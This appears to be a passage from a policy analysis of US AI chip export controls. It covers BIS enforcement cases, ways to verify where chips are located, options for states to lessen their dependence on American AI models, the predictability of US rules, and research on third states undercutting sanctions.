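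Applied Materials paid the maximum penalty for acting on its own reading of the rules. It had lawfully sold about $1.4 billion of equipment to the Chinese chipmaker SMIC between 2016 and September 2020, when BIS sent it a letter requiring a license, according to Mondaq's *Applied Materials Enforcement Action*. The company then began building machines in Massachusetts and finishing them in South Korea, reasoning that the Korean work made them foreign products outside American control. BIS replied that a machine begun in the United States and completed abroad with American-shipped parts remains American, and that the company had adopted the process only to avoid licensing. Applied Materials (2026) attributes the shipments to a misunderstanding of the regulations, and says that the Justice Department and the Securities and Exchange Commission closed their investigations without action.

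The settlement also included a three-year denial of export privileges, which BIS suspended as long as the company pays the fine and completes two audits, according to Mondaq's *Export Enforcement Update*. This is closer to the threat in the example. For a company whose whole business depends on exporting, the denial would cost far more than the fine, and it takes few of BIS's resources unless BIS has to carry it out.

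David Peters, who runs export enforcement at BIS, still thinks the fines are too low, according to Free Press Journal's *US Goes All-In On Export Controls, Bigger Fines, Tougher Enforcement*. CSIS's *Trump Administration Ratchets Up Export Control Penalties* reports that pending bills could raise the fines, and that government training and outreach have slowed while penalties have risen. Higher penalties combined with less training and outreach make partial compliance harder to sustain, because they push companies toward overcompliance.

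These cases are less informative about open refusal. BIS had to learn about the shipments before it could punish them, whereas a company that announces what it won't do has already told BIS. The only uncertainty is whether BIS will act. Governments don't pay these fines, so the response to a state is to change what its companies can buy.

### What the issuing state can check

Verification still matters when a partial complier refuses some obligations publicly, because the issuing state has to believe the complier about the ones it accepts. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) examines ten checks that could be working within about a year and rates how reliably each would catch a violation. The ratings are Avellar and Grunewald's judgment, not test results.

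Checks on a chip's location get the best ratings. On-site inspections rate high, but they need staff and access to the building. Inspectors can also be deceived, as US prosecutors allege happened in a 2026 case involving three men affiliated with the server maker Super Micro. Video inspections are cheaper and rate medium.

A cheaper way to check a chip's location is to time its reply to a message. Each advanced chip holds a unique cryptographic key, so a server at a known location can send it a challenge and confirm which chip answered. Signals in optical fiber travel about 200 kilometers per millisecond, so a chip that answers within 5 milliseconds, round trip, is at most 500 kilometers away. A server in Johor would wait at least 38 milliseconds for a reply from a chip in Shanghai, about 3,800 kilometers away. Avellar and Grunewald estimate that the chip software would cost under $1 million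 and the servers $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. The method cannot detect chips in transit or in storage, and a capable adversary could defeat it.

Tang and Tran report that early versions of the location check place a chip only to within a few hundred miles. That is enough to tell Malaysia from China, but not the Malaysian state of Johor from Singapore, just across a narrow strait. If Malaysia and Singapore accepted different conditions, the check could not show which set applied to a given chip.

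BIS could also choose chips at random by serial number and ask their owners to send them to a nearby US embassy within 24 to 48 hours. If half of an operator's chips were missing, five requests would have a 97 percent chance of including at least one of them. If a tenth were missing, the chance would be only 41 percent, and BIS would need about 30 requests to reach 95 percent. Data centers already replace about 0.45 percent of these chips each year because they fail, or nine in a fleet of 2,000, so 30 requests would add a noticeable burden. BIS would also need a register of chip owners, which does not exist yet.

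Checks on users and uses are weaker. Exporters can screen a customer's owners before a sale, which rates medium, but this tells them nothing about what happens afterwards. Comparing a customer's stated purpose with its line of business rates low. The most useful check for the November 2026 rule on data centers is probably an audit of how much computing power an operator has assigned to each customer, which also rates medium. Avellar and Grunewald would have cloud companies add up:

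computing work = peak speed × utilization × time × number of chips

The rule limits capacity at a given moment to 12 million total processing performance, regardless of how much work the chips do over months. An auditor would therefore need the logs that show which chips an operator assigned to whom, but not records of how busy the chips were.

This suggests that partial bargains are more likely to hold when BIS can check compliance. BIS can check whether an operator has kept its chips in Malaysia, but it mostly has to trust a promise to keep military work off them. Tang and Tran make a similar point about the H200 licenses, whose conditions on users are hard to audit once the chips are in China.

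Better hardware could eventually narrow this gap. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, finds that the mechanisms a treaty would need most, such as on-chip meters that count calculations, are also the least mature. He cites one estimate that development would take 18 months to four years, and that it would take another four years for enough of the new chips to come into use. A state that negotiates now should expect to rely on today's checks into the 2030s.

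Funding also limits the checks. Morrison Foerster reports that Congress raised BIS's budget by 23 percent for fiscal 2026, and the administration has asked for $450 million for 2027. Avellar and Grunewald think even that would not fully close the gap, and want exporters and accredited private auditors to do much of the checking. No such accreditation exists yet. A host state might accept a private auditor more readily than a US official, although both would report to the same agency.

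### Making American access worth less

In the example, the actor began refusing again once American access was worth less to it. States without leading AI labs have several ways to make that access worth less to them. In *Sovereign by necessity?*, Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) weigh these options after the June 2026 order against Anthropic, which cut off allied governments and businesses along with everyone else.

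One option is to make the loss less likely by treaty or agreement. Woodward and Rogoyski want allies to seek published criteria for restrictions, prior consultation, exemptions and remedies, much as governments do for energy supplies. This would cost little, but how far allies can rely on the issuing state's promise depends on its record. Woodward and Rogoyski give the example of satellite navigation, where the United States stopped degrading the civilian GPS signal in 2000 but could still deny the service in a crisis, and Europe built Galileo anyway.

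They call the parallel with Galileo close, and it does show that friendly states will pay a lot for independence. But a satellite system is largely finished once it is in orbit, so Europe could build Galileo once and then maintain it. They cite estimates by the research group Epoch AI that the cost of training a leading model has grown about 2.4 times a year since 2016, which amounts to about 80-fold in five years. At that rate, a state that matched the best AI models this year would have to spend more than twice as much to match them next year. Most states will therefore look for a fallback rather than try to match the best models.

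Running models domestically is the most practical fallback. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that domestic hardware for sensitive government and infrastructure work would cost tens of millions to the low hundreds of millions of dollars, and that adapting an openly published model to a national language would cost a few million. If a state with this fallback loses access to the best American model, it loses only the difference in value between the two. For example, if the American model is worth 100 to the state and the fallback 40, it loses 60 instead of 100.

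That difference varies by task. In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. British and American government evaluators tested it on a simulated corporate network that takes 32 steps to break into. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average and finished once in ten attempts. The leading American models reached step 28.5 on average, and the best finished six or seven times in ten. A state might find such a model adequate for sorting documents but still want an American one for finding flaws in its power grid's software.

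Open-weight models are limited insurance against a cutoff. Moonshot recommends at least 64 linked AI processors to run Kimi K3. A government can afford that many, but a whole economy would need far more, and most would be American chips. The state would have exchanged some dependence on American models for dependence on American hardware. This is probably still a good exchange, because installed chips keep working after a cutoff, while access to a model on someone else's servers can end overnight. The supply of new open models is also uncertain. In July, Washington was reportedly considering restrictions on Chinese open models, and Beijing could stop its companies from publishing them. Woodward and Rogoyski advise states to store the weights themselves instead of relying on a download site.

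Sharing costs helps smaller states. The EU plans four or five computing centers of about 100,000 processors each, and the UAE has financed a supercomputer in India that runs on American chips. But the partners must agree on who gets to use the machine, and imported processors keep the American government involved. A think tank index that Woodward and Rogoyski cite found a foreign partner in about 70 percent of national AI projects, and four-fifths of those partners were American. These projects may help local industry a good deal, but they lower the value of American access only if they replace American supply, and most do not.

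### Whether the issuing state is predictable

The decision rule assumes that obeying removes the risk. If an actor suspects it could lose access even if it obeys, only the added risk from refusing should count. In the earlier example, access is worth 100 and refusing carries a 0.3 chance of losing it. If the actor thinks there is a 0.1 chance of losing access even with full compliance, refusing adds only 0.2 to the risk. The expected loss from refusing is then 20, less than the 25 it would save, so the actor declines both obligations even though the issuing state's threat is unchanged.

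The United States has given others some reason to think this way. It ended India's exception for Iranian oil even though India had cut its purchases, put Singapore under a new license requirement even though Singapore allows inspections, and reserved the right to reimpose the June order on Anthropic. The Dutch got a clearer bargain in 2024, but Congress may soon undo it.

The Affiliates Rule, which BIS published on September 30, 2025, shows the problem from an exporter's side. It extends Entity List restrictions to any foreign company that is at least 50 percent owned by listed parties, directly or indirectly. Their stakes are added together, so a company owned 30 percent by one listed party and 20 percent by another is covered, as National Law Review's *BIS's 50% Rule* explains. Control without ownership does not count. Before the rule, an exporter could usually check a customer's name against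 a list. Under the rule, it has to find out who owns the customer and who owns those owners.

Six weeks later BIS suspended the rule for a year as part of a trade truce in which China suspended its restrictions on rare earth exports. The Federal Register notice set the rule to return automatically on November 10, 2026. Less than two weeks before that date, BIS had still not published an extension, according to Dechert's *A Reprieve, Not a Repeal* (2026). On November 9, the day the suspension was due to lapse, BIS published an extension through January 10, 2027. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Extends Suspension Of Affiliates Rule Through January 10, 2027* (2026) notes that this matches the extended truce and that BIS gave no other reason.

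The year-long suspension was consistent as a bargain with China, since each side held back its restriction while the other did, but it was close to arbitrary for a supplier in Germany or Japan. A company that dropped a customer in October 2025 to comply lost the sales, while a competitor that delayed might have kept the customer. Companies therefore have reason to spend as little as possible on a new American rule until it has survived a round of trade talks. BIS expected the suspension to save only 245 license applications, so few sales were directly at stake, but every exporter with foreign customers had to decide whether to prepare.

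Critics also say enforcement has been inconsistent. FDD's *Commerce Department Admits Failure To Enforce AI Export Controls on China* (2026) argues that Commerce left a gap for a year after it dropped the AI Diffusion Rule in May 2025 by not making clear whether sales to Chinese companies' overseas subsidiaries still needed a license. It treats the May 2026 guidance on these sales as an admission of that failure. The argument is partly overstated, since the October 2023 license requirement had not lapsed. But the guidance let buyers keep using chips they had obtained without a license, so an operator that had complied strictly would have turned away business that its less careful competitors kept.

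The biggest test of enforcement will be the case involving Nvidia, the largest chip supplier. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that officials were still waiting for Nvidia to explain its compliance practices and wanted to know whether any violations were isolated or part of its culture, according to VOA's *Nvidia reinstates Jensen Huang as CEO as US probes alleged chip exports*. He stressed that this was a question for investigators, not a finding. The United States can hardly deny export privileges to the company that makes most of its AI chips, so any penalty will probably be a fine or new conditions, a restraint that smaller companies cannot count on.

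### What third states have done to sanctions

Political scientists have a longer record of third states undercutting sanctions, which has happened for decades. The best-known study is Bryan Early's *Busted Sanctions* (2015), which covers more than sixty years of American sanctions and combines statistics on trade and aid with case studies. Early distinguishes states that trade with a sanctioned country for profit from states that give it aid for political reasons. His main example of trade for profit is the United Arab Emirates' trade with Iran, and his main example of political aid is Soviet and later Venezuelan help for Cuba. American sanctions achieved their goals less than a third of the time, and he finds that both kinds of support made success less likely.

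His most surprising finding is that close American allies were often among the worst offenders. They had the trading companies and connections to profit, and they could expect Washington to forgive them. Under the decision rule, an ally's possible loss is large but unlikely.

Later work points to the role of companies. Colin Barry and Katja Kleinberg found in a 2015 article that American companies responded to sanctions by investing more in third countries that kept trading with the target, which preserved some indirect access to its market. Maxim Chupilkin, Beata Javorcik and Alexander Plekhanov found that after Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022, European exports to Armenia, Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan rose sharply, especially in sanctioned goods. The extra trade replaced only a small part of what Russia had lost. Early and Keith Preble found that the US Treasury had moved from many small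 fines for sanctions violations to a few very large ones.

Cause and effect are hard to separate in this research. Traders may be drawn to a sanctioned country because its government clearly won't give in, in which case the sanctions would have failed even without those traders. Most of the states Early counts had also never accepted the sanctions, so they were non-participants rather than partial compliers.

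The main objection to applying Early's findings to AI is that the goods are so different. A third state that undercuts an oil or grain embargo usually has its own supply or can buy from many sellers. Malaysia cannot make an H100, and every chip it passes on or rents out came from a supplier that BIS can stop. The United States can therefore punish a third state by withholding the same goods it is trying to control, which it could rarely do when the goods were wheat or machine parts. The aims also differ. Early asks whether sanctions changed the target's policy, while American chip controls are meant to slow China down, so a third state that lets through a tenth of China's demand has not defeated them.

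This objection is strong for advanced chips, but it weakens as Huawei's processors improve, because a host state will have another seller to buy from. It fails altogether for a model's weights, because a third state would need to pass them on only once.
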